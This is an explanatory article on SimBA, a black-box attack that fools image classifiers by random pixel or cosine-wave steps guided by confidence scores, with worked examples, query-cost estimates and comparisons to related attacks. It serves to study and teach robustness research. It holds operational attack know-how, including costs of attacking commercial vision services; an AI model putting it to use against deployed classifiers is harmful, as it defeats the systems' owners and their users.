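# SimBA: black-box attacks on image classifiers by random steps along pixel and frequency directions

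## What does an attacker who sees only confidence scores have to solve?

SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, is an algorithm that makes an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing the picture very slightly. It needs no access to the classifier's internal workings. It submits altered copies of the picture, compares the confidence scores that come back, and keeps the alterations that lower the score of the correct label. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, offered it as a baseline for judging more elaborate attacks and wrote it in fewer than 20 lines of code. It was appealing because it needed far fewer submissions than the attacks of the previous two years.

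### Images, scores and adversarial examples

A classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The list is a vector, or a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and altering the picture moves the point. ResNet-50, the network that Guo and colleagues attacked in most of their tests, takes pictures of this size. Inception v3, another common test target, takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

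The classifier turns that vector into a list of scores, one for each category. A final operation called softmax puts every score between 0 and 1 and makes them add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The category with the highest score becomes the label. For example, a toy classifier for three animals might return 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for fox and 0.10 for dog, and so label the picture "cat". If the picture does show a cat, 0.70 is its true-class score, the probability the classifier gives to the correct label of the original image.

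An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to an image could alter a network's prediction more or less at will. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give an example in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, where a network that recognises a tiger cat answers "bus" after a small, specific change to the pixel values. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. Researchers are still studying why adversarial examples exist; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines this question for convolutional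 networks, which include ResNet-50.

If a misclassified image almost always lies close to the original, the attacker can search for one in a small region around the original. To reach it, the attacker has to cross a decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer switches from one label to another.

### What the attacker can see

How hard the search is depends on what the attacker gets to look at. In the white-box setting the attacker holds the model itself and can compute the gradient, a list of slopes that tells, for each of the 150,528 numbers, how fast the true-class score rises or falls as that number grows. One backward pass through the network yields the whole list, and the attacker then moves the image in the direction of steepest descent. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, put the cost of a successful white-box attack on an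 ImageNet classifier at as few as 10 gradients. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 categories.)

In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the model's output. Each submitted image, together with the scores or label the model returns, is a query. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists query access among an attacker's capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and gives a model hosted by a cloud provider as the typical case. A score-based attack uses the confidence scores, while a label-only attack, which many papers call "hard-label" or "decision-based", uses only the predicted label.

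An attacker who sees confidence scores learns much more from each query than one who sees only the label. If a small change lowers the cat score from 0.70 to 0.69, the score-based attacker learns that the change helped, while the label-only attacker sees "cat" both before and after. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the label-only attacker's objective as a step function that is flat nearly everywhere and jumps at the boundary, so small trial changes reveal no slope. Label-only attacks therefore have to search in a narrow zone around the boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains.

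Researchers disagree about whether real systems return confidence scores. Brendel and colleagues argued that they rarely do, which makes label-only attacks more important. Guo and colleagues pointed to Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai, two commercial image-recognition services that return continuous scores. Both positions have some support, because products differ. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, noted that Google Photos labeled pictures without giving scores, while Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only some of the top categories, and those scores did not add up to 1. SimBA in its basic form requires slightly more than Google Cloud Vision provided, because every query must return the score of the correct label.

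An attacker can also use few queries or none by building an adversarial example against a surrogate model, a classifier the attacker owns, and hoping that the example also fools the target classifier. This often works, but Ilyas and colleagues observed that such examples do not always transfer, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a label chosen in advance, which is harder because crossing the nearest part of the decision boundary may produce a different wrong label.

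### How large is a change?

"Slightly" needs a number. Write δ for the perturbation, the vector of changes added to the image. Carlini and Wagner set out three measures that the field uses, all of them norms, or ways of assigning a size to a vector. The L0 norm counts how many entries of δ differ from zero. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square the entries, add them, take the root. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. Take an image of only four colour values and three different perturbations:

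| Change to the four values | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three have the same L2 norm, though one is a single sharp spot and another is a faint change across the whole image. The contrast is greater in a full-size image, where shifting each of 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of about 3.88, and switching 15 values from fully off to fully on gives about the same. A viewer might well notice the 15 switched values but miss the small shift. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly. They also count L0 in whole pixels, whereas the table above counts single colour values, so L0 figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

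SimBA uses the L2 norm to measure how far an altered image is from the original. Any image within a maximum distance ρ, called the norm cap, counts as visually the same as the original.

### The problem in symbols

With x for the original image, y for its correct label and p(y | x + δ) for the true-class score of the altered image, Guo and colleagues state the attacker's task as follows:

minimise p(y | x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ < ρ and queries ≤ B

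B is the query budget, the maximum number of queries the attacker can make. The white-box version of the problem has no such limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the score of the chosen wrong label, under the same two limits. The formula omits the condition that every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early score-based attack, includes this condition explicitly.

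The attacker wants a different label, but the label either changes or it doesn't, so there is no slope to follow. The formula therefore uses the true-class score, which changes smoothly, as an imperfect substitute. If the toy classifier's scores go from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the true-class score has dropped a long way but the label is still "cat". At 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 the attack has worked, and there is no reason to push the score any lower. Chen and colleagues instead used the gap between the logarithm of the true-class score and that of the highest other score. They took logarithms because a well-trained network often assigns nearly all its probability to one category, which obscures changes among the rest.

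### What a query costs

Guo and colleagues cite a price of $1.50 per 1,000 images for Google's service and estimate that some earlier attacks might cost up to $150, or 100,000 queries, for each image they altered. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* still lists that rate for label detection, with the first 1,000 images each month free and a lower rate above five million. Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 when Ilyas and colleagues checked, so an attack needing a million queries would have cost $2,400.

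Besides costing money, queries take time, because commercial services respond slowly and limit how fast a customer may submit images. The operator may also notice and block a long run of nearly identical pictures from one account. Guo and colleagues consider an attack a smaller security risk if query limits easily defeat it. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) also warned in *AutoZOOM* that defenders may think a model is robust merely because they tested it with an inefficient attack.

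The obvious plan for a score-based attacker is to estimate the gradient by finite differences and then proceed as in the white-box case. The attacker raises one colour value by a tiny amount h, queries the altered image, subtracts the original score and divides by h, which gives approximately the slope for that value. Repeating this for all 150,528 values in the image takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original. At Google's price, that is about $226 for one gradient, which is good for one step. Ten steps would cost about $2,260. The two-sided formula that Chen and colleagues used, which compares a small increase with a small decrease, is more accurate but needs about twice as many queries.

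Estimating the full gradient is too slow even when the attacker runs the model on their own hardware. For Inception v3, the two-sided formula needs 536,406 evaluations per gradient, and Chen and colleagues report that each takes tens of milliseconds on a graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds each, one gradient takes about three hours. Their attack, ZOO, instead picks a colour value at random, uses two queries to estimate its slope, and changes that value immediately. In practice, they did this in batches of 128. SimBA is closely related, but it tries a step without estimating the slope first.

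An attacker can do a great deal with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested this in *Prior Convictions* on 1,000 random ImageNet images. They took the true gradient, kept the correct sign for a random 20 percent of its entries, and set the remaining signs at random. Half of those random signs are correct by chance, so about 60 percent of all the signs were correct, which is only modestly better than guessing. A single step in the resulting direction, changing every colour value by 0.05, still fooled the classifier on more than 60 percent of the images.

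### The attacks of 2017 and 2018

Several research groups had used this slack before SimBA appeared, and Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with the earlier attacks. Two of the main ones use only the predicted label. Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. Opt-attack, by Cheng and colleagues, looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, using a binary search to measure the distance in each direction it tries.

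The other three attacks use scores. The QL ("query-limited") attack, from Ilyas and colleagues' paper on limited queries and information, estimates the gradient by natural evolution strategies. It adds and subtracts patterns of random noise, weights each pattern by the difference in score, and averages the weighted patterns. Bandits-TD, from *Prior Convictions*, saves queries by reusing the estimate from the previous step and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. AutoZOOM, by Tu and colleagues, estimates the gradient along random directions in a much smaller space, then enlarges the result to full size with either image resizing or an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images.

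These were the leading methods in early 2019, and many more have been published since. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for black-box attacks, implements 29 query-based attacks.

### Perpendicular directions

SimBA differs from these methods by taking its directions from an orthonormal basis. On a flat sheet of paper, two arrows of length one drawn from the same point, one pointing east and the other north, form such a basis. They are perpendicular, and any spot on the sheet can be described by how far it lies along each arrow. A spot 3 east and 4 north is 5 from the start, by Pythagoras. If both arrows are turned 45 degrees counterclockwise, they are still perpendicular, still have length one, and can still describe every spot. The same spot is now about 4.95 along the first arrow and 0.71 along the second, and its distance from the start is still 5. The turned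 arrows are therefore also an orthonormal basis of the sheet.

Now suppose the sheet represents all grey images of two pixels, with east for the brightness of the left pixel and north for the brightness of the right. A step along one of the original arrows changes a single pixel. After the turn, a step along the first arrow brightens both pixels together, and a step along the second brightens the right pixel while darkening the left. Both bases describe the same images, but a step in the turned basis changes the whole image instead of one pixel. A full-size colour image needs 150,528 mutually perpendicular arrows, and the attacker can choose which set to use.

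## How does SimBA work, step by step?

SimBA takes four inputs: a picture x, its correct label y, a set Q of perpendicular directions of length one, and a step size ε, the length of the change it tries along each direction. The attacker chooses only Q and ε. In the pixel version, each direction in Q stands for one colour value of one pixel. With ε = 0.2, which Guo and colleagues used in all their ImageNet tests, a step might raise the green value of a single pixel by a fifth of its full range.

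### The loop

The attack starts with a perturbation δ of zero and one query, which returns the scores of the unaltered picture. It then repeats these steps for as long as the correct label has the highest score:

1. Draw a direction q at random from those in Q not yet drawn.
2. Query x + δ + εq. If the true-class score is lower than the last recorded one, add εq to δ, record the new score and return to step 1.
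3. Otherwise query x + δ − εq. If the true-class score is lower than the recorded one, subtract εq from δ, record the new score and return to step 1.
4. If neither change lowered the score, leave δ alone and discard q for good.

Drawing without replacement is equivalent to shuffling the list of directions once and going through it in order. Checking whether to stop needs no extra query, because the query that led to the last kept step already returned the scores of the other labels. Trying plus before minus is a convention, and *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attack via Exploiting Loss Smoothness* (Tran, Lu and Zhang, 2021) gives the same algorithm with minus first.

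SimBA accepts the first sign that helps, even if the other sign would have helped more. Comparing the two would take two queries for every direction, and skipping the comparison is a large part of what makes the attack query-efficient.

SimBA decides whether to keep each step by checking only whether the true-class score fell. Replacing that score with its logarithm would not change the run, since the logarithm falls whenever the score does. ZOO, the earlier attack by Chen and colleagues, needed logarithms because it uses the size of each change. SimBA only needs the change to be large enough to appear in the digits the classifier returns. If a service rounded its scores to whole percentages, most single-pixel steps would produce no visible change, and SimBA would discard them.

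Because SimBA looks only at the original label's score, it can also reject a change that fools the classifier. Suppose the toy animal classifier from the previous section gives cat 0.40, fox 0.35 and dog 0.25, and a trial change produces 0.41, 0.42 and 0.17. The label is now "fox", so the attacker has an adversarial example, but SimBA as published rejects the change and continues because the cat score rose. An attacker can fix this by checking the label after every query.

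For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label y′ and tracks its score instead. SimBA keeps a change if the score of y′ rises, and stops when y′ has the highest score. Guo and colleagues write this as minimising −p(y′ | x + δ); the rest of the loop is unchanged. The targeted version needs the score of y′ from every query, including at the start, when it may be close to zero. If a service returns only its top few labels and y′ is not among them, the attacker has no score to compare.

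### A worked example

Take a grey picture of four pixels, all at mid-grey (0.5), and a classifier with two labels. The classifier computes a margin z and gives the correct label whenever z is above zero. For a perturbation δ the margin is

z = 1 + w·δ, with w = (3, −1, 0.5, −2)

so brightening pixel 1 makes the classifier surer of the correct label, while brightening pixel 4 makes it less sure. Softmax turns the margin into a true-class score of 1/(1 + e^−z), which falls whenever z falls. The step size is 0.2, and the shuffle happens to put the pixels in the order 2, 4, 1, 3.

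| Query | Trial change | Margin z | True-class score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.0 | 0.731 | starting point |
| 2 | pixel 2, +0.2 | 0.8 | 0.690 | keep |
| 3 | pixel 4, +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.599 | keep |
| 4 | pixel 1, +0.2 | 1.0 | 0.731 | reject |
| 5 | pixel 1, −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.450 | keep; label changes |

The attack ends after five queries with δ = (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.2). It never touches pixel 3. The perturbation's L2 norm is √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.346.

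An attacker who knew w could have reached the decision boundary with a smaller total change. The shortest path goes in the direction opposite to w and has length 1/‖w‖₂ = 1/3.775 = 0.265. It changes each pixel in proportion to its weight: pixel 1 by about −0.21, pixel 2 by 0.07, pixel 3 by −0.035 and pixel 4 by 0.14. SimBA instead changes pixels by 0.2 each, regardless of their weights.

The order in which SimBA draws the pixels also matters. If it had drawn pixel 3 first, it would have used two queries on it (adding the step raises the margin to 1.1, subtracting it lowers the margin to 0.9) and kept the second change. It would then have changed the other three pixels as before, for a total of seven queries and a norm of 0.4. Pixel 3 lowers the margin by only 0.1 but adds as much to the squared norm as pixel 1 does.

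### How many queries does a direction cost?

A direction costs one query if the first sign works and two if it doesn't, whether or not the second sign turns out to help. If the first sign works with probability s, the expected cost is

1·s + 2·(1 − s) = 2 − s

Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, depending on the data set and the classifier. If an update means trying one direction, s is between 0.5 and 0.6.

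Guo and colleagues sampled directions at random and found that at least one of the two signs, plus or minus, lowers the score for 73% of pixel directions and 98% of low-frequency cosine directions. If only one sign ever worked for a given pixel direction, and it was equally likely to be plus or minus, the first try would succeed for 36.5% of pixel directions, and each direction would take about 1.64 queries on average.

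The likely explanation is that for some directions both signs work. Along a single direction the score is a curve, and for a small step α it changes by roughly

αb + ½hα²

where b is the slope of the curve at the current picture and h measures how it bends. If the curve were a straight line (h = 0), exactly one sign would lower the score. If it bends upwards strongly enough, with ½hε at least as large as the size of b, the current picture sits near the bottom of a small valley and neither sign helps. If it bends downwards just as strongly, the picture sits near the top of a small hill and both signs help. Suppose valleys and hills are equally common. Then 27% of pixel directions have no useful sign, another 27% have two, and the remaining 46% have one. The first try succeeds for 27% plus half of 46%, which is 50%, and the average cost comes to 1.5 queries. An average of 1.4 would need somewhat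 more hills than valleys.

Tran and colleagues sort each direction into three cases: the first sign works, the second sign works, or neither works. They single out the third case, a valley, because it uses two queries without changing the image.

### How far does the picture move?

Every kept step has length ε and is perpendicular to every other kept step, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of their sum. Write α₁, α₂, …, α_T for the amounts by which SimBA moves along the first T directions, each of them ε, −ε or, for a discarded direction, 0. Then

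‖δ‖₂² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² ≤ Tε²

and therefore ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√T. The two sides are equal only if SimBA kept a step along every one of the T directions. With K kept steps, the norm is exactly ε√K. Guo and colleagues point out that this holds for any orthonormal basis, so it covers cosine directions as well as pixels.

The norm of the perturbation grows with the square root of the number of kept steps, so a hundred steps move the image only ten times as far as one. A norm of 5 allows (5/0.2)² = 625 kept steps at ε = 0.2, and 2,500 at ε = 0.1. SimBA doesn't cap the norm, but an attacker who has to stay within a limit ρ can stop after (ρ/ε)² kept steps. In their ImageNet tests, Guo and colleagues limited untargeted runs to 10,000 directions and targeted runs to 30,000. At ε = 0.2, this guarantees a norm of at most 20 for untargeted runs and about 34.6 for targeted ones, though successful runs usually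 ended far below these limits.

The bound is this tight because the steps are perpendicular. Two perpendicular steps of 0.2 move the image by 0.28, whereas two steps along the same direction would move it by 0.4 if they had the same sign. If they had opposite signs, they would cancel, and the attacker would have used the queries without changing the image.

The bound also gives a rough check on the published averages. For the pixel version against ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues report a mean of 1,665 queries and a mean norm of 3.98. At 1.5 queries per direction, these queries cover 1,110 directions. If 73% of those led to a kept step, there would be about 810 kept steps and a norm of 5.7, but the reported norm corresponds to only about 400 full steps. Part of the gap arises because a few very long runs raise the mean number of queries more than the mean norm. The rest is probably because either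 fewer directions help as a run goes on or the limits on pixel values cut some steps short.

### Keeping pixel values valid

If a pixel's red value is already 0.95, a step of +0.2 would take it to 1.15, outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues' pseudo-code doesn't handle this case, so anyone implementing SimBA has to add code that does. The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0.

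Clipping the final sum x + δ once cannot increase the perturbation's L2 norm. Each original value lies between 0 and 1, so moving an out-of-range value to the nearest limit brings it closer to the original. In the example, clipping reduces the change in the red value from 0.2 to 0.05. Since no entry of δ grows in magnitude, the bound ε√T still holds.

If SimBA clips the picture after every step and builds the next step on the clipped picture, the bound on the total change still holds in the pixel basis, where each colour value is visited at most once, but it can fail in other bases. For example, suppose a picture has two grey pixels with values 0.9 and 0.4, the basis is the pair of turned arrows from the end of the previous section, and the step size is 0.4. A step along the first arrow adds 0.283 to both pixels, and clipping cuts the first pixel's change to 0.1. A step backwards along the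 second arrow then subtracts 0.283 from the first pixel and adds 0.283 to the second, for a total change of (−0.183, 0.566). Its norm is 0.594, although two steps of 0.4 should give at most 0.566. The bound fails because clipping changed the direction of the first step, so the second was no longer perpendicular to it. An implementation can avoid this by storing the unclipped δ and clipping only the copy it submits.

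Clipping also affects which directions succeed. If a colour value is already 1, a positive step leaves the clipped picture and its score unchanged, so SimBA wastes a query before trying the negative step. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) addresses a related problem. Its attack always tries to use the full norm allowed, but clipping shortens the change, so the L2 version measures the unused length and uses it in the next change.

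### Why do such crude steps work?

Guo and colleagues' intuition is that if the decision boundary is close to the image, the exact direction towards it hardly matters. A first-order calculation, which treats the score as a linear function of the pixel values, estimates the effect of an inexact direction.

Let g be the gradient of the true-class score. A step of length ε along q changes the score by about ε(g·q) if the sign is plus, and by the opposite amount if it is minus. The correctly signed step therefore lowers the score by about

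ε|g·q|

Now suppose that g stays the same throughout the attack and that SimBA goes through all n directions of the basis. Write c for the list of the gradient's coefficients, cᵢ = g·qᵢ. SimBA finds the right sign each time, so the total drop is ε(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|), or ε‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute values. The perturbation has length ε√n. Steepest descent, the white-box attacker's move straight against the gradient, would lower the score by its length times the length of the gradient, or ε√n‖c‖₂. (Changing to another orthonormal basis does not alter a vector's length, so c is as long as g.) At equal norm, SimBA achieves the fraction

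‖c‖₁ / (√n ‖c‖₂)

of the drop that steepest descent achieves. The fraction reaches 1 when all the coefficients have the same size, because equal steps are then the ideal steps. It is small when a few coefficients dwarf the rest. For the four-pixel example a full pass would give 6.5/(2 × 3.775), or 0.86. If the coefficients follow a Gaussian bell curve around zero, the fraction is √(2/π), about 0.80.

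So knowing only the signs of the coefficients, and nothing about their sizes, costs the attacker about a fifth of the drop. The true cost of SimBA's method comes from the directions it never tries. After T directions drawn at random from n, the expected drop is only T/n of the full one, while the length has shrunk by √(T/n), and the fraction falls to about

0.80 √(T/n)

For a picture with 150,528 colour values and 625 kept steps, the fraction of the perturbation's length that points against the gradient is 0.051. A SimBA perturbation of norm 5 therefore lowers the score about as much as a perturbation of norm 0.26 straight against the gradient, and its direction is almost perpendicular to the best one. SimBA still works because the decision boundaries of undefended classifiers are so close to ordinary pictures that a perturbation twenty times larger than necessary can cross them before the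 change becomes obvious. If the attacker knew a small set of directions that contained most of the gradient, drawing only from that set would raise the fraction. Low-frequency cosine directions are an attempt to find such a set.

A calculation that assumes a constant gradient is best read as a description of the average step. Guo and colleagues plotted the change in score against the step size for random directions, using the better sign for each, and the average was almost a straight line for both pixels and cosine waves. Individual directions can depart from that line. Some eventually raise the true-class score as the step grows, and the 27% of pixel directions where neither sign lowers the score could not exist if the score were exactly linear. The calculation is therefore less reliable for any particular step, and even less so for a long run that takes the picture far from where it began.

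SimBA makes the second query because the true-class score does not change linearly with the image, so subtracting εq might raise the score even when adding it did too. If the change were linear and adding εq raised the score by 0.002, subtracting it would lower the score by 0.002, and the attacker could take that step without checking. The check guarantees that the recorded true-class score never goes up.

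### Choosing the step size

By the same calculation, a smaller ε makes the change to the image less visible but requires more queries. Each kept step lowers the score by an amount proportional to ε, so halving ε doubles the number of kept steps, K, needed to reach a given drop. The perturbation's length is ε√K, so it shrinks by a factor of √2.

At a fixed norm of 5, an attacker can take 625 steps of size 0.2, with a total length of 125, or 2,500 steps of size 0.1, with a total length of 250. The expected drop in the correct class's probability is proportional to total length, so the smaller step size achieves twice the drop but uses four times as many queries. Guo and colleagues make the same point when they say that a smaller step size ε allows quadratically more queries at the same norm. Reducing the step size stops helping once the attacker runs out of directions to try or money for queries.

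The bend in the score curve also favours small steps. Whether a direction is a valley depends on how ½hε compares with the slope, so a shorter step finds a useful sign more often. However, rounding in the returned scores favours longer steps, since a very short step may not visibly change them. Guo and colleagues concluded that SimBA is not very sensitive to ε and that the choice should depend mainly on how large a norm the attacker can accept.

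The SimBA paper kept ε fixed throughout a run and named an adaptive step size as an obvious improvement. Tran and colleagues took up this idea, arguing that a fixed step is too small where the score falls steeply and too large where it barely changes, which lengthens the perturbation for almost no gain. They also thought SimBA was wrong to discard the two failed queries at a valley, where a step in either direction raises the score. Those two scores and the recorded one are enough to fit a parabola and move to its lowest point. If the recorded score is 0.700, the plus side gives 0.710 and the minus side 0.720, the lowest point is a sixth of a step towards plus, at about 0.6996, a tiny gain that requires no further query.

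Tran and colleagues' modified attack, BABIES, keeps the fixed step for the first tenth of the run to learn the typical size of a drop on that picture. It then takes longer steps after unusually large drops and shorter ones after small drops. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with cosine directions, it cut the average number of queries from 8,761 to 6,115 and raised the success rate from 95.5% to 100%, while the average norm rose from 8.8 to 9.1. So some of SimBA's queries return information that it doesn't use. But on the one picture where they compared the two bases, varying the step made the pixel version slower. The score is much more jagged along single pixels than along cosine waves, and curves fitted to it predicted badly. Methods more sophisticated than a fixed step and a direct check may therefore not help the pixel version much.

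### Relatives in optimisation

Little in the loop was new in 2019. Andriushchenko and colleagues class SimBA as a variant of random search, which they trace to L. A. Rastrigin's 1963 work. Rastrigin's method picks a random point on a sphere of fixed radius around the current position and moves there if the objective improves. SimBA also uses a fixed radius, but it draws from a finite list of perpendicular directions without repeating any, and if a step doesn't help, it tries the opposite one before moving to the next direction.

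With the pixel basis, SimBA is also a form of coordinate descent, which improves one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. ZOO does coordinate descent too, but it sets the size of each change from an estimated slope. SimBA's steps have a fixed size, so each query tests the exact change that SimBA will keep if it helps.

In optimisation, direct search methods compare the objective at a few trial points around the current one and move to a better point if they find one, without estimating a gradient. Many of these methods shorten the step when every trial point fails, but SimBA does not. The method most similar to SimBA is the stochastic three points method, which repeatedly draws a random direction, compares the current point with the points one step forwards and one step backwards, and moves to the best of the three. SimBA instead stops at the first improvement, which saves a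 query about half the time, and never draws the same direction twice.

The case for SimBA as an attack is empirical. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for random search on a smooth objective, but it does not cover SimBA as published. The theorem assumes that the random steps average to zero, have a sufficiently large expected overlap with every possible gradient, and shrink in proportion to 1/√T for a run of T steps. Under these conditions, the smallest expected gradient size during the run shrinks at the same rate. SimBA's steps do not shrink, and its directions run out after n draws. A version that drew with replacement and used a smaller ε for longer runs would come closer to meeting the conditions. Even then, a vanishing gradient would only mean that the search had reached a flat region, where the classifier might still give the correct label. The theorem also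 does not account for the limits on pixel values.

### Steps that SimBA cannot undo

Andriushchenko and colleagues object that SimBA cannot undo a poor step. Each new direction is perpendicular to all earlier ones, so after SimBA moves by +ε along one direction, no later step changes the perturbation's component along it. With pixel directions, for example, if SimBA raises a pixel's green value, that value stays raised until the run ends.

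With a constant gradient this would do no harm, since a step in the right direction would remain right. Trouble arises when the effect of one pixel depends on another. Take a two-pixel picture with the margin

z = 1 − δ₁ − 2δ₂ + 12δ₁δ₂

and a step size of 0.2. If SimBA draws pixel 1 first, brightening it lowers the margin from 1 to 0.8, and SimBA keeps the change. Brightening pixel 2 would now raise the margin to 0.88, because of the last term, so SimBA darkens it instead and reaches 0.72. If it draws pixel 2 first, brightening it lowers the margin to 0.6, and darkening pixel 1 then brings it down to 0.32. The second result is much better for the attacker, and the first run cannot reach it. To get there it would have to reverse both of its steps, and it has no directions left.

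Guo and colleagues chose perpendicular directions without replacement so that no two steps would cancel. Andriushchenko and colleagues object to this property. The more the gradient has changed since a step was taken, the more likely it is that reversing the step would be a useful correction rather than a waste. In a short untargeted run, the image changes little, so there is little to correct. A targeted run usually takes thousands of queries and changes the image much more, so the objection should matter more there.

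Never repeating a direction also brings little benefit, at least for pixels. Under a constant gradient, drawing T times with replacement from n directions gives the same expected drop in the score, but repeated steps add up and make the perturbation longer by a factor of about √(1 + T/n). For 10,000 draws from 150,528 pixel directions, the perturbation would be 3% longer. The rule matters more when there are fewer directions to draw from. With 2,000 draws from 2,000 directions, the perturbation would be 41% longer. An attacker using the full pixel basis could thus allow repeats, which give a chance to correct mistakes, without making the perturbation much longer, though few repeats would occur by chance in 10,000 draws.

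Andriushchenko and colleagues also criticise SimBA's steps as too small to make good use of each query. Square Attack starts with a perturbation that fills the norm cap, then changes it in square patches of pixels, overwriting earlier patches where that helps. This suits an attacker who gains nothing from staying below the cap. SimBA starts from zero and stops as soon as the label changes, so if the picture is close to the decision boundary, the final perturbation may be only a small fraction of the cap. Andriushchenko and colleagues recognise this difference in aim, and describe SimBA as an attack that seeks small perturbations and is still competitive in its number of queries.

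## How do pixel directions and cosine directions differ?

The attacker chooses the step size and Q, the set of directions. Guo and colleagues tested directions that each change one colour value of one pixel, and directions that each add a faint cosine wave across the whole picture. On ImageNet pictures, the typical attack needs fewer queries with waves, but a minority of pictures are hard to attack this way. On very small pictures, waves have no advantage.

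### The pixel basis

Each vector in the pixel basis has length one, with a 1 for one colour value and a 0 for all the others. Any two of these vectors have their 1s in different places, so their dot product is zero and they are perpendicular. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such vectors, and a program can draw one at random just by picking a row, a column and a colour channel (red, green or blue).

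### The cosine basis

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, represents an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo and colleagues point out that the JPEG image format relies on the DCT because low-frequency waves carry most of a photograph's recognisable content, while high-frequency waves often carry noise.

It is easiest to start with a single row of d pixels, numbered i = 0 to d − 1. In their lecture notes, Romberg and Davenport (2019) give the basis vectors as

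ψⱼ(i) = N(j) cos[(π/d)(i + ½) j], for j = 0, 1, …, d − 1

with N(0) = √(1/d) and N(j) = √(2/d) for every other j. The number j counts half-waves across the row. At j = 0 the vector is flat, at j = 1 it falls once from bright to dark, and at j = 2 it falls and rises again. The ½ places each sample at the middle of a pixel. The squared cosines add up to d/2 along the row, or to d for the flat vector, and N(j) rescales each vector to length one.

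A two-dimensional wave is the product of one wave running down the picture and another running across it:

q(i₁, i₂) = N(j₁) N(j₂) cos[(π/d)(i₁ + ½) j₁] cos[(π/d)(i₂ + ½) j₂]

Here i₁ and i₂ are the pixel's row and column, and each pair (j₁, j₂) gives a different wave. The DCT of a one-channel picture X is a grid V of coefficients, one for each wave. To compute a coefficient, multiply the picture by the wave pixel by pixel and add up the results:

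V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁) N(j₂) Σ X(i₁, i₂) cos[(π/d)(i₁ + ½) j₁] cos[(π/d)(i₂ + ½) j₂]

where the sum runs over all d² pixels. The inverse transform goes the other way. It multiplies each wave by its coefficient and adds the waves together, which gives back the original picture exactly.

Both directions preserve length because the waves are perpendicular. Strang (1999), in *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, proves that they are perpendicular without computing any dot products. He uses the symmetric matrix that replaces each value in a row with twice itself minus its two neighbours, treating the value beyond each end as a copy of the end value. Applying this matrix to ψⱼ multiplies it by 2 − 2cos(πj/d). The cosine vectors are therefore eigenvectors of the matrix, each with a different multiplier, and eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different multipliers are perpendicular. The result carries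 over to two dimensions because the dot product of two product waves is the dot product of their vertical parts times that of their horizontal parts, and so is zero unless both parts match.

Now write the picture as a sum of waves and square its length. Every cross term between two different waves is zero, which leaves

‖X‖₂² = Σ V(j₁, j₂)²

Changing one cosine coefficient by 0.2 changes the image by exactly 0.2 in L2 norm, the same as changing one pixel value by 0.2.

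### One wave on a 4 × 4 grid

For d = 4 and j = 1, the formula gives √(1/2) times the cosines of 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° and 157.5°:

ψ₁ = (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653)

The wave with j₁ = j₂ = 1 is this vector multiplied by itself, once down the grid and once across:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.427 | 0.177 | −0.177 | −0.427 |
| Row 1 | 0.177 | 0.073 | −0.073 | −0.177 |
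| Row 2 | −0.177 | −0.073 | 0.073 | 0.177 |
| Row 3 | −0.427 | −0.177 | 0.177 | 0.427 |

The squares of the sixteen entries add up to 1, apart from rounding.

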